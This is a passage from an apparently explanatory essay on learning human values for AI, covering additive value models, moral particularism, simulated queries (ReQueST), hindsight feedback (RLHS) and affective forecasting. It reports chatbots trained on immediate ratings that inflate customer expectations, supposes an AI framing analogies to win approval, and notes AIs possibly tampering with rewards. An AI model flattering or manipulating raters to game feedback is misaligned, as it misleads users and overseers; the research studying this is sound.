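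Status quo bias is harder to account for. If people rank the same two lives differently depending on which one they already have, then either already having a life is good in itself or some of their answers are mistakes. As with Vera's lost queen, we can't tell which from the choices alone.

People's choices also depend on the details of the story. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive, so it may be a better option. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, suggests another reason why small changes have large effects. On his account, intuition compares a new case with the closest past experiences. If the story is short and unrealistic, intuition fills the gaps with details from those experiences, even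 details that contradict the story. For example, someone who has owned several computers may find it hard to believe that a machine never fails. If he is right, people rating an option nobody has experienced could partly be rating something more familiar.

### When values add

A value model is additive if it gives each feature a value of its own and sums them:

v(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

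An additive model scores an option by adding up a separate value for each of its features. If two options have the same level of some feature, its value cancels when we compare them, so preferences over the other features can't depend on that level. Adding fixed values for each wine and each dish therefore can't reproduce the choices of someone who prefers red wine to white with beef but white to red with fish.

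The economist Gérard Debreu proved a converse in 1960. It applies when at least three features matter, the features vary continuously, and preferences have no sudden jumps. If preferences over every group of features don't depend on the levels of the other features, then some additive formula ranks all the options correctly. With only two features, the result needs an extra condition.

Debreu's result concerns rankings. A reward model also needs the right differences between scores, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses them to predict how often people choose each option. For those differences to be right, adding a feature must raise the score by the same amount whatever else the option contains.

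### A combination missing from the data

Consider ways of unburdening yourself. Let a be 1 if someone or something that understands you responds, and 0 if not. Let b be 1 if no other person ever learns your secret, and 0 if someone does. Confiding in a friend gives (1,0) and writing a diary gives (0,1). Blurting the secret out to a bored stranger gives (0,0). Suppose the value of each option is

v = a + b + c·ab

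The number c is the *interaction*, or whatever the two features are worth together beyond their separate values. Raters choose the friend over the stranger 73% of the time, choose the diary over the stranger just as often, and split evenly between the friend and the diary. These choices fit scores of 1 for the friend, 1 for the diary and 0 for the stranger, but they don't constrain c, because ab is zero in all three options.

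Now offer a machine that understands you as well as a friend does and keeps everything secret, which is (1,1).

| c | What it would mean | Value of the machine | Predicted chance of choosing it over the friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The two goods simply add | 2 | 0.73 |
| −2 | Each good spoils the other | 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | People can at last say what they have never told anyone | 7 | over 0.99 |

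The two features never appear together here, whereas pleasure and consent always did, but in both cases, more comparisons of the same kind don't help. Changing c has no effect on the loss, so ordinary training leaves it at its initial value. A learner will add the values of the two goods if c starts at zero or if training penalizes large weights. Adding is then an inductive bias, because the raters' choices support it no better than they support the other two rows.

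If raters compare the new machine with the friend, their answers will reveal c. But every combination of features can have its own interaction. Twenty features that are either present or absent form 190 pairs and over a million groups of two or more, too many to ask raters about. A developer has to assume that most interactions are small and guess which ones aren't.

### Wholes and parts

Philosophers have long argued that some interactions between goods are large. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called a whole an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, as does mere consciousness, but that the conscious enjoyment of beauty is one of the greatest goods. Interactions can also be negative. Pleasure is normally good, yet a torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse.

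Nozick's later writing on the machine suggests an interaction of this kind. He describes a man whose friends and critics only pretend to admire his art, and whose children secretly detest him. The man enjoys his success because he believes it is real, and Nozick concludes that people want a life to which happiness is a fitting response. If so, illusory pleasure is worth less than the same pleasure in a life that deserves it, and giving reality a fixed number of points would be wrong. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary pleasure and reality separately and compare how much extra pleasure is worth in the real and illusory worlds. None of the experiments in the table measured this.

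Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) attacks a common way of arguing about such matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates it with two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

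Kagan replies that the inference assumes each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount in every case. In another pair of cases that differ only in this way, killing may seem far worse. If one pair were enough to settle the matter, the two pairs would prove contradictory conclusions. He also asks why moral factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication.

By the same reasoning, Rowland's result shows that most people think reality matters when Boris is equally happy either way, but not how much reality would matter to someone in great pain. Multiplication also has a problem, though. If reality multiplied the value of pleasure, an entirely unreal life would be worth nothing however pleasant, and the 42% who would accept the machine don't seem to think that.

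### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Moore. According to his *holism* about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that a remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. If the mood is too sombre, an inoffensive joke may be especially welcome.

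For Moore, each part keeps its own value in every whole, and the interaction belongs to the whole. On Dancy's view, the parts themselves contribute differently in different company. In the example this is only a matter of where to put the brackets, since

a + b + c·ab = a(1 + c·b) + b

The left side fits Moore's view and the right side fits Dancy's, but both predict the same choices. A value model needs the right c, whichever philosopher has described it correctly.

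Dancy and other *particularists* use holism to argue that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. Their opponents reply that a feature can count for an option in one case and against it in another while still following a rule short enough to write on one line. For example, when c is −2, being understood adds a point if the secret gets out and subtracts one if it doesn't. Selim Berker raises a more awkward objection, that if no finite formula ever turns the reasons in a situation into a verdict, it is unclear what it means to say that a reason counts in favour of anything.

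Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue from the way people learn moral words. Their chapter *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) describes how a verdict can change as facts come in. We judge an act wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, right when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more lives were lost as a result. People learn to make such judgments from a limited number of examples and can then judge new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible unless right actions shared a pattern that learners could pick up and that could be described in non-moral terms.

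*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) offers a limited defence of the particularist view that no such common pattern exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares moral skill with knowing the word "and". Speakers who know that "and" joins two statements also understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", though these uses may share no core meaning. An experienced judge might similarly know many ways cruelty can matter and recognise a new one.

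The learning argument seems right that what people learn must have some regularity, even if nobody can write it down. But this is of limited help with new combinations, because all three values of c in the table are regular patterns that fit everything the raters have said. People who learned from the same examples could agree about friends and diaries for years and then disagree about the machine, even if none of them had learned badly.

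### The almost-illegal teddies

So far the difficulty has been finding out how people value a combination, but for some combinations their values may not yet determine an answer. Stuart Armstrong, in *Beyond the human training distribution*, imagines an AI chief executive trained on examples of good and bad business decisions, with the goal of raising the company's share price. It turns the company over to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly grown from cloned human brain tissue, that serve as companions and personal assistants. Shareholders receive the prototypes at the annual meeting, and everything that follows goes as the AI planned. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence. The teddies bring them prestige, listen to their troubles and run their social media accounts very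 well.

One surprise here is that benefiting the shareholders is no longer the same as raising the share price. Armstrong doesn't regard this as a moral puzzle, because someone can estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare it with the money they lost. But he expects most readers to want more time and information before deciding whether it was right to make the teddies, and he could see himself deciding either way. He thinks people would reach a view through analogies, such as pets, servants and the medical use of human tissue. The result might depend on which analogy came to mind first.

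Armstrong calls human values in such cases "under- (but not un-)defined", meaning that existing commitments rule out some answers without singling one out. The law was underdefined in this way when southern states began to leave the United States in the winter of 1860–61. The Constitution seemed to forbid secession, but it was unclear whether the federal government could stop it by force. President James Buchanan concluded that it couldn't. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, relied on his war powers and fought. Both extended existing law in a recognisable way.

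This claim is more modest than the one in Kripke's puzzle, since Armstrong doesn't doubt that ordinary cases have right answers. He proposes *value extrapolation*, the idea that an AI should learn to extend moral concepts to new situations much as people do. He argues that people's extensions may be contingent but are rarely stupid. Hardly anyone, for instance, would conclude that the AI should hack the stock ticker to make it display a high price. He accepts that people sometimes extend their values in evil directions, and thinks they do so more readily than an AI would.

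A system with this skill would avoid many disasters. But if people's verdicts depend on the order of the analogies, "extend concepts as people do" doesn't determine a single verdict on the teddies. Whoever presents the case could also influence the verdict. An AI seeking approval for its teddies could mention pets first and brain tissue last, then truthfully report that people had endorsed the plan. Developers could present each case in several orders and treat the answer as settled only if it stayed the same.

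They might also tell the AI to leave unsettled cases alone. Armstrong thinks a very capable system couldn't always do that. Even an ordinary company might hire someone who later spends their salary on making such teddies, and an AI that could foresee this would have to decide whether preventing it was worth the drawbacks. One commenter on his post suggests people could also judge the new world by interacting with it. That would give them better information than imagining it, but perhaps too late to reverse the decision.

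### Features that nobody has represented

The secret-keeping machine combines two features that already have names. The teddies may be different. Human tissue, service and companionship are all familiar, but half-sentient brain tissue might have experiences unlike those of any person or pet. Call the new feature z, and suppose that the true value of an option is

v = a + b + c·ab + d·z

In every option the raters have seen, z is zero, and no description mentions it because nobody has thought of it. The value model therefore has no input for z and gives the same score to two options that differ only in z.

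Sometimes people can judge an unfamiliar option by their existing values once they learn the facts. In the 1910s, factory workers painted watch dials with radium and licked their brushes to a fine point, before they knew what radiation would do to them. They didn't need a new value to object to this practice, because they already cared about their health. De Font-Reaulx's method handles such cases well, but it can't determine the value of a new kind of experience in itself. A full description of the teddies' brain tissue might not be enough to determine it either.

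An unknown interaction is also easier to detect than a missing feature. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of the model on choices among the friend, the diary and the stranger, each with a different starting value for c. The copies' scores will agree for all three but differ for the secret-keeping machine, so the developer will know to ask people about it. If an option differs from a familiar one only in z, each copy will give the two options the same score, and the developer will see no reason in the scores to ask about the new one.

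## Asking people to judge simulated behaviour before it happens

A developer could find out how people value a machine that understands them and keeps their secrets by building one and letting them try it. When an option is dangerous or irreversible, it is better to simulate it and ask people to judge the simulation. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail an early version of this idea, called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

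The paper illustrates this with the trolley problem. A train is heading down one track, and its driver can divert it onto another. In this example, a consequentialist wants the train to hit as few people as possible, while a deontologist will not divert it into anyone.

| People on current track | People on other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Diverts | Diverts |
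| 0 | 3 | Stays | Stays |
| 1 | 5 | Stays | Stays |
| 5 | 1 | Diverts | Stays |

If the training data contain only situations like the first three, a user's labels can't show which view the user holds. ReQueST is designed to construct the fourth situation and ask the user to label it, even if it rarely occurs.

### How ReQueST chooses its questions

The program first learns a model of the environment from recordings of past behaviour. Given a situation and an action, the model predicts what happens next. A chain of these predictions is called a *trajectory*, written τ. The program creates trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

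An ensemble of neural networks then learns to predict the labels. The reward for a step is the average of the rewards for the three labels, weighted by the labels' predicted probabilities. In one test, the reward was 1 for a good step, 0 for a neutral step and −10 for an unsafe step, so a step predicted to be neutral with 80% probability and unsafe with 20% probability would get −2. The program uses the updated networks to create new trajectories, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts in the real environment only after that, choosing actions with a high predicted reward.

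Nobody can calculate which question would most improve the agent's later performance in a realistic environment, so ReQueST uses four simpler aims to produce trajectories for the user to label. Some trajectories maximise the disagreement among the networks, because labels there are likely to change the predictions. Some have the highest predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Others have the lowest predicted reward and provide examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data. The rest are as different as possible from anything the user has already labelled, which helps early on, when the networks' uncertainty estimates are still poor.

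For each aim, a function J measures how well a trajectory serves it, and the program searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability that the environment model assigns to the trajectory's starting situation and to each consequence that follows. The number λ sets how much weight this measure of realism gets. Suppose a familiar trajectory has a J of 0.1 and a log probability of −10, while a strange one has 0.9 and −50. If λ is 0, the program shows the user the strange one because its J is higher. If λ is 0.1, the totals are −0.9 for the familiar trajectory and −4.1 for the strange one, so the program shows the familiar one.

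### From simulated users to real ones

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, steering a point around a trap to a goal, and playing a car-racing game. In the first two tasks, they made the test environment very different from the training environment. For example, the digits 0 to 4 appeared only in the test, and the point started in the corner near the trap instead of the opposite corner, where it had started in training.

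ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of methods in which people judged only behaviour from the training environment. In the navigation task, its reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained by the other methods failed 75% of the time, because those methods almost never encountered the trap during training and so had no labels for it.

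Asking the user about cases with high predicted reward also exposed a bad extrapolation. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the reward model predicted high reward for going even further in that direction. The program therefore presented the far corner to the user, who labelled it neutral, and this corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

ReQueST's advantage depended on the change of environment. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models in the environment they had been trained for, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. The users were simulated by programs that looked up the correct label. Modelling the environments was also easy, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the laws of motion for the navigation task by hand and trained the digit generator on all ten digits, including the five missing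 from the training environment. These results therefore show the benefit of asking about unfamiliar situations when the simulator can already portray them.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena in the first person and had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, and a network learned from their recordings to predict the next video frames. Giving feedback took only another ten hours. For each short simulated clip, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well things were going at each moment.

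The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them mistakes by the contractors who were exploring. Leaving out the recordings with falls did not significantly change the final agent's safety. People can therefore teach an agent to avoid an event that is missing from its data, at least if they can see the danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe and unsafe states differ very little.

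The people's curves rewarded closeness to an apple, so an agent that followed them perfectly would have walked up to one and stayed there. The researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating the apple.

In another version of the arena, where the agent had to avoid touching two red blocks, the learned simulator made the blocks appear in arbitrary places if they were out of view in the first frame, so the researchers restricted where the agent could start. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to test a finished agent before its release. Video generation has improved greatly since 2022, which should help with apples and cliffs. But the method also needs people to recognise danger when they see it, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise.

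### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

A person who rates a chatbot's advice usually has to guess where the advice will lead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this guess is a weak point in ordinary training from human feedback. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot for help. If she rates the conversation straight away, her rating depends on how she expects the purchase to turn out, which the chatbot has just influenced. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations.

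In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets her needs. She, or a model playing her part, sees this outcome before giving a rating. The simulator doesn't use the conversation to predict how well a given purchase turns out, so the chatbot can't make a television turn out better in the simulation by praising it. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot therefore has no incentive to distort the prediction, even if the simulator is inaccurate. Their argument holds for what the chatbot tells the customer, but the chatbot also influences what she buys. If the simulator consistently overrated one brand, training would still reward the chatbot for steering customers towards it.

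How far ahead the simulation should run depends on how much the distant future matters. Suppose each step of an outcome is worth between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Then everything after step N can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, this limit falls from 9 when N is 0 to about 0.05 when N is 50. If γ is 0.99, it falls only from 99 to about 60. An impatient customer would learn nearly everything she needs from fifty simulated steps, but they could leave out most of what matters about a technology that changes people's lives over decades.

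Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback. A customer's true utility was −1 for buying something that didn't meet their requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

One shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned almost perfect ratings but gave its simulated customers an average utility of −0.71. Training on feedback given after seeing simulated outcomes raised the utility to 0.18. It was still 0.12 when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes, so a fairly rough simulation can be useful.

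In a separate study, 200 people shopped with the help of another pair of chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good until people learned whether they had bought the right thing. People only tested the chatbots, and Llama provided all the training feedback. But in each of ten sampled scenarios, Llama chose the same one of two shops as most human participants.

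RLHS corrects mistaken beliefs about facts. The experimenters told every customer what the product had to do, so once customers knew the outcome, they had little left to dispute. A simulation of the semi-sentient teddy bears could show shareholders what owning one would be like, but they would still have to decide whether that made it right to create the bears.

### Questions about neglected features

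The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* prompted people for better demonstrations of the features they had neglected. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead asks people to choose between simulated movements. In the paper's example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee keeps it well away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot keeps what it has learned about the laptop, discards its estimate of how much distance from the person matters, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. It then shows the user two movements chosen to reveal as much as possible about how much distance from the person matters, and tells the user which feature to focus on.

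In simulations, choosing questions this way improved on the standard method by an average of 13% after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of a kitchen task. In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way and explaining what to focus on both helped the robot recover the intended reward.

But a user who thinks only about one feature, such as the robot's distance from a person, doesn't reveal how to weigh it against others, such as keeping the cup upright. In the simulations where users had neglected only one feature, the versions with explanations did well at first and then got worse as the answers accumulated. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The same would happen with pleasure and consent. Comparing (10,0) with (4,4) is informative because the rater has to weigh both. Telling the rater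 to think only about consent would make the question easier but remove the trade-off.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) do without a simulator. One language model plays the role of a person with a stake in the task, and another plays a facilitator. The two models produce a short list of measurable features and estimate a plausible range for each. For pandemic policy, the list might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The program generates outcomes by drawing a random value for each feature from its range. It then collects choices between outcomes that differ in at most two features and fits a weighted sum to those choices. The choices can reveal the weights even though many of the outcomes could never happen.

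The researchers compared how the learned reward and the intended reward ranked 500 simulated trajectories, scoring agreement from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the version closest to practical use, a language model made the choices after reading a description of the goals that a careful person could have written. For one set of goals in a task about giving insulin, the method scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for asking a language model to write the reward directly. For one set of pandemic goals, it scored −0.43, which means it tended to rank trajectories in the wrong order. A much more detailed description raised this score to 0.32, which suggests that the first description left out something important.

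No people made any of these choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could reason sensibly about outcomes that are physically impossible.

### Strange because new, or strange because impossible

Reddy and colleagues had a related problem in the racing game. When their program generated whole trajectories freely, the results were incomprehensible, even with a high λ, so they had to start each trajectory from a real recorded situation and make the rest follow the environment model's predictions. In the navigation task, by contrast, ReQueST worked with a λ of 0, so its queries could be about any point on the map. For digit recognition, an intermediate value worked best.

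No value of λ can fully solve this, because a trajectory can be improbable for two reasons. It might show a smeared picture of a road, which looks like nothing in the world, or a working machine of a new kind, which nobody has built yet. Only the machine is worth asking people about, but a low λ lets in both and a high λ tends to keep both out.

The formula penalises unusual starting situations and unusual consequences, but not unusual actions, so new behaviour can still appear in the questions. Even with the strictest setting, some of the racing questions showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could. ReQueST could therefore generate questions about a strange act in a familiar world more easily than questions about a world that has already changed.

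The simulator then has to extrapolate to predict what the strange act would lead to. If it has learned from records of people confiding in friends and now simulates people confiding in a machine, it might show them becoming happier or gradually losing touch with everyone they know. Both outcomes could fit the records equally well, so the simulator's inductive bias would determine which one the raters see. If they see the happy outcome and approve of it, their approval may depend on a prediction that nobody chose deliberately.

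A developer can reduce this risk by showing people both futures and recording a separate verdict on each. The verdict that the lonely future is bad remains useful even if the simulator can't estimate how likely that future is. Someone can estimate the probabilities later, when there is better evidence, and combine them with the verdicts. This works if the possible futures include the real one and if people judge a simulated future as they would the real thing.

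### What the description leaves out

Every simulation or story also leaves things out. One chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained with hindsight advised a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. It recommended a $950 model and didn't mention a $770 model with adjustable racks. In training, the simulated outcomes had covered the product the customer bought but not the alternatives. Customers couldn't see what they had missed, so their feedback did little to train the chatbot to mention it.

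Surveys about future technology involve similar choices. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Every task came with a short description and an AI-generated picture. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than those involving mental or physical health.

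The researchers kept the descriptions similar in length and tone, told the image generator not to include people, and left the AI agent out of the pictures to avoid suggesting what it might look like. These are sensible ways to make 45 tasks comparable. But for the task of supporting someone in emotional distress, a picture of a crying teenager would have been just as accurate as one without people, and might have produced different answers. Respondents who had never done a task had to answer hypothetically, so they depended even more on the description.

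Open questions can reveal considerations the researchers overlooked. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, showed 488 Germans a scenario about AI that gives legal advice or proposes settlements in place of a judge. They asked which risks and benefits people saw and how they weighed them, and the answers covered a wide range of both. Respondents choosing between two prepared options could not have added considerations of their own. Open questions can therefore partly make up for features missing from a value model, because a respondent may name one that no developer had listed, provided the scenario gives them some reason to think of it.

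In the earlier example, a doctor secretly erases a patient's memory of a dead friend. One simulation might start when the patient wakes up and show the next ten cheerful years. Another might start a week earlier, when the patient tells a neighbour that they never want to forget their friend. Both could be true of the same patient. The first shows everything that matters if harm depends on how a life feels, but it leaves out the most important fact if harm depends on the patient's wishes. Whoever chooses the starting point therefore influences the verdict, and can't choose neutrally without already knowing which features matter. The patient's hindsight doesn't help, because they never find out that the memory was erased.

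### A billion combinations

Even with a perfect simulator and a fair narrator, there are far too many options to ask people about. Suppose thirty features might matter, and each is either present or absent. That gives 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A person who judged one every second without stopping would need about 34 years.

The task becomes manageable if only single features and pairs of features affect the value. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs, so the value model needs just 465 numbers. Raters could compare each option that has one or two features with the option that has none. At 100 answers per comparison, that makes 46,500 answers, fewer than the 100,000 comparisons on which Christian and colleagues trained some of their reward models. If the effects of the features add up, as Merker and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume, 30 numbers are enough.

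Those 46,500 answers would provide no evidence against interactions among three or more features, because no option in the data has more than two features. A single three-way interaction would change the value of every option that has all three features, which is one option in eight, or about 134 million.

Testing randomly chosen combinations would help. Any given group of three features has a 93% chance of appearing together in at least one of twenty such combinations. But a random combination has about fifteen of the features, and a rater would have to consider all of them at once. Merker and colleagues began from the observation that people lose track of some features when teaching much simpler tasks.

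Random testing also works badly for larger groups of features. An interaction among ten features would affect more than a million options, but only one random combination in 1,024 would contain all ten. If there were a thirty-first feature that nobody had listed, the number of combinations would double while the survey stayed the same.

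## Predicting how unlived circumstances would feel

Even an accurate simulation shows a new way of life only from the outside, so the people judging it must predict how living that way would feel. Illness and disability provide a good test of these predictions, called affective forecasts, because researchers can compare what healthy people expect with what patients report.

Patients usually rate their own state of health higher than healthy people rate the same state from a description, as Jølstad (2023) explains in *Adaptation and illness severity*. Non-disabled people tend to imagine that life with a disability would be miserable, but people with disabilities report being almost as happy as everyone else.

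People who are ill can also expect too much from getting better. In 2008, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues reported that patients with kidney failure overestimated how much a transplant would improve their quality of life. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), a review and set of experiments on affective forecasting, Levine, Lench and colleagues put the gap between prediction and experience in that study at 0.84 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average prediction was more extreme than about 80% of the later reports. The gap was 0.58 standard deviations in a study of reactions to HIV test results and only 0.15 in a study of dialysis, so the error varies widely even within medicine.

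### Why patients and the public disagree

*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) collects the arguments in 82 articles about whose ratings of health are more accurate. Many of the articles include the argument that healthy people fail to foresee how they would adapt to worse health. For example, a cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair aerobics, get better at using their remaining abilities, or come to care about different things.

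Another explanation is that healthy people focus on what an illness takes away. A description of paralysis mentions walking but not friendship, music or food, which may be as enjoyable as before. The description also draws attention to the onset, which is often the worst part, although most of a long illness comes later.

Patients may also judge by a different standard. Daily frustrations may no longer bother someone with multiple sclerosis much, so she feels better than outsiders expect. Or she may have changed her idea of good health, so that a rating of 7 out of 10 no longer means what it meant before she fell ill. Part of her disagreement with outsiders is then about the scale, not how she feels.

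Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years. They multiply each year of life by a value for the person's health, where 1 is full health, and have to decide whose ratings to use for that value. According to Helgesson and colleagues, guidelines in England and Wales recommend values from the general public, while the Swedish agency that decides on drug subsidies prefers values from people who have the condition.

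Choosing between the public's and patients' valuations can reverse a decision. Suppose the public values a condition at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.8. One treatment cures the condition for ten years, and another gives patients six extra years of life with the condition. The cure produces the larger gain under the public's value, but the extra years do under the patients' value.

| Whose value | Benefit of ten years' cure | Benefit of six extra years |
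|---|---|---|
| The public's (0.5) | 5 | 3 |
| Patients' (0.8) | 2 | 4.8 |

The patients' value makes extending their lives look better but curing them look less worthwhile.

Those who favour patients' values mostly argue that patients know what the condition is like. Those who favour the public's values reply that taxpayers fund the treatment, that patients have an interest in the result, and that adaptation can hide a real loss. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people may learn to bear poverty but shouldn't have to. Jølstad accepts that some adaptation is bad overall, such as when it depends on denial, but argues that it still reduces suffering, and that being poor and happy is better than being poor and miserable.

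This dispute is only partly about forecasting. If the cyclist's goals have changed, her earlier and later ratings could both be accurate reports of what she valued at the time. Even with better forecasts, a health service or a developer training a value model would have to decide which rating to use.

### The impact bias

Psychologists usually study affective forecasts by asking one group, the forecasters, to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be some time afterwards. After the event, the psychologists ask the people who went through it, the experiencers, how happy they are. The two groups may be the same people. If forecasts were accurate on average, the two groups' mean ratings would be equal.

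People often mispredict how they would feel in circumstances they haven't experienced. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe studies in which people overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a break-up, and academics overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after failing to get a permanent post. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate the strength or duration of future feelings the *impact bias*.

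One reason people overestimate how events will affect their happiness is *focalism*, thinking too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be going on. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, but did so less if they first wrote down how they would spend the following days. Another reason is that people overlook their own ability to cope. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) showed in six studies that people overestimate how long bad feelings will last, and attributed the error to this oversight.

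### Predicting one thing and reporting another

Levine and colleagues argue that the usual method exaggerates the bias. Researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate winning an election, and then ask how happy they will be "in general". Because people have just imagined the victory, they may instead predict how they will feel about it. The researchers then compare that prediction with people's later reports of how happy they are in general, which they collect without mentioning the election.

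To test this, Levine and colleagues asked 394 American students to predict how they would feel if Barack Obama won the 2008 presidential election. Obama's supporters predicted almost the same happiness whether the question was about their happiness in general (7.43 out of 9) or about his victory (7.50). After the election, those who reported their general happiness had overestimated the effect, as in earlier research, while those who reported how they felt about the result had been much more accurate. Obama's supporters were slightly happier about it than they had predicted, and John McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted.

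In a separate study, the researchers asked people how they had understood the general question. At least three quarters had taken it to be about the election.

In another experiment, on exam grades, some students predicted only their general happiness. Others first predicted how they would feel about their grade, which made it clear that the question about general happiness was about something else. Among students who did worse than they expected, asking about the grade first reduced the average error in predicting general happiness from 1.94 points to 0.63. The table shows predictions and later reports on a nine-point scale, using general happiness for the first group and feelings about the grade for the second.

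| Grade | General happiness, predicted | General happiness, reported | Happiness about the grade, predicted | Happiness about the grade, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 4.42 | 6.36 | 4.34 | 4.04 |
| As expected | 7.81 | 6.45 | 6.42 | 6.33 |
| Higher than expected | 8.27 | 6.55 | 7.33 | 7.78 |

Only about ten students in each group got the grade they expected, and about ten did better, so the lower two rows are uncertain. But the grades strongly affected how students felt about them and hardly affected their general happiness.

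Levine and colleagues compared 84 earlier studies. When researchers asked after a delay, people had overestimated their general feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations and their feelings about the event by 0.37. When researchers asked immediately, the average overestimate was 0.16 for general feelings and almost zero for feelings about the event.

In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) reply that this comparison left out studies that contradict it, misclassified others, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. When they recalculated, the overestimate was 0.53 for questions about the event asked after a delay and 0.50 for those asked immediately. They also suggest that the grade experiment worked by reducing focalism, not by clearing up a misunderstanding.

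In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues reply to critics of their original study that the extra questions mentioned only the grade, and that students who answered them expected to think about it as much as the other students did. They also point out that the gap between general questions asked after a delay and the other kinds of question remains even with the critics' corrections.

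Researchers disagreed over whether a two-minute delay matters. Levine and colleagues had people read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predict how bad they would feel after reading the story itself. The average prediction was 4.92 out of 9. People who read the story averaged 4.33 when asked immediately afterwards, but 2.93 when they first watched a neutral two-minute video. A forecast can therefore be roughly right about someone's immediate feeling but wrong about how they will feel two minutes later.

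Both sides accept that people overestimate how much events will change their general mood. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, studied 643 students awaiting exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. In both groups, people predicted the strength of their feelings about the event better than how often they would have those feelings or how the event would affect their mood. The error about mood grew with time. A rater judging a new way of life may therefore correctly foresee how strongly they would feel when thinking about the change, but overestimate how much time they would spend thinking about it.

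### Forecasts of ordinary days

Most of this research concerns unusual events. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening for a week to predict how they would feel the next day, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their phones also prompted them nine times a day to record how they felt then.

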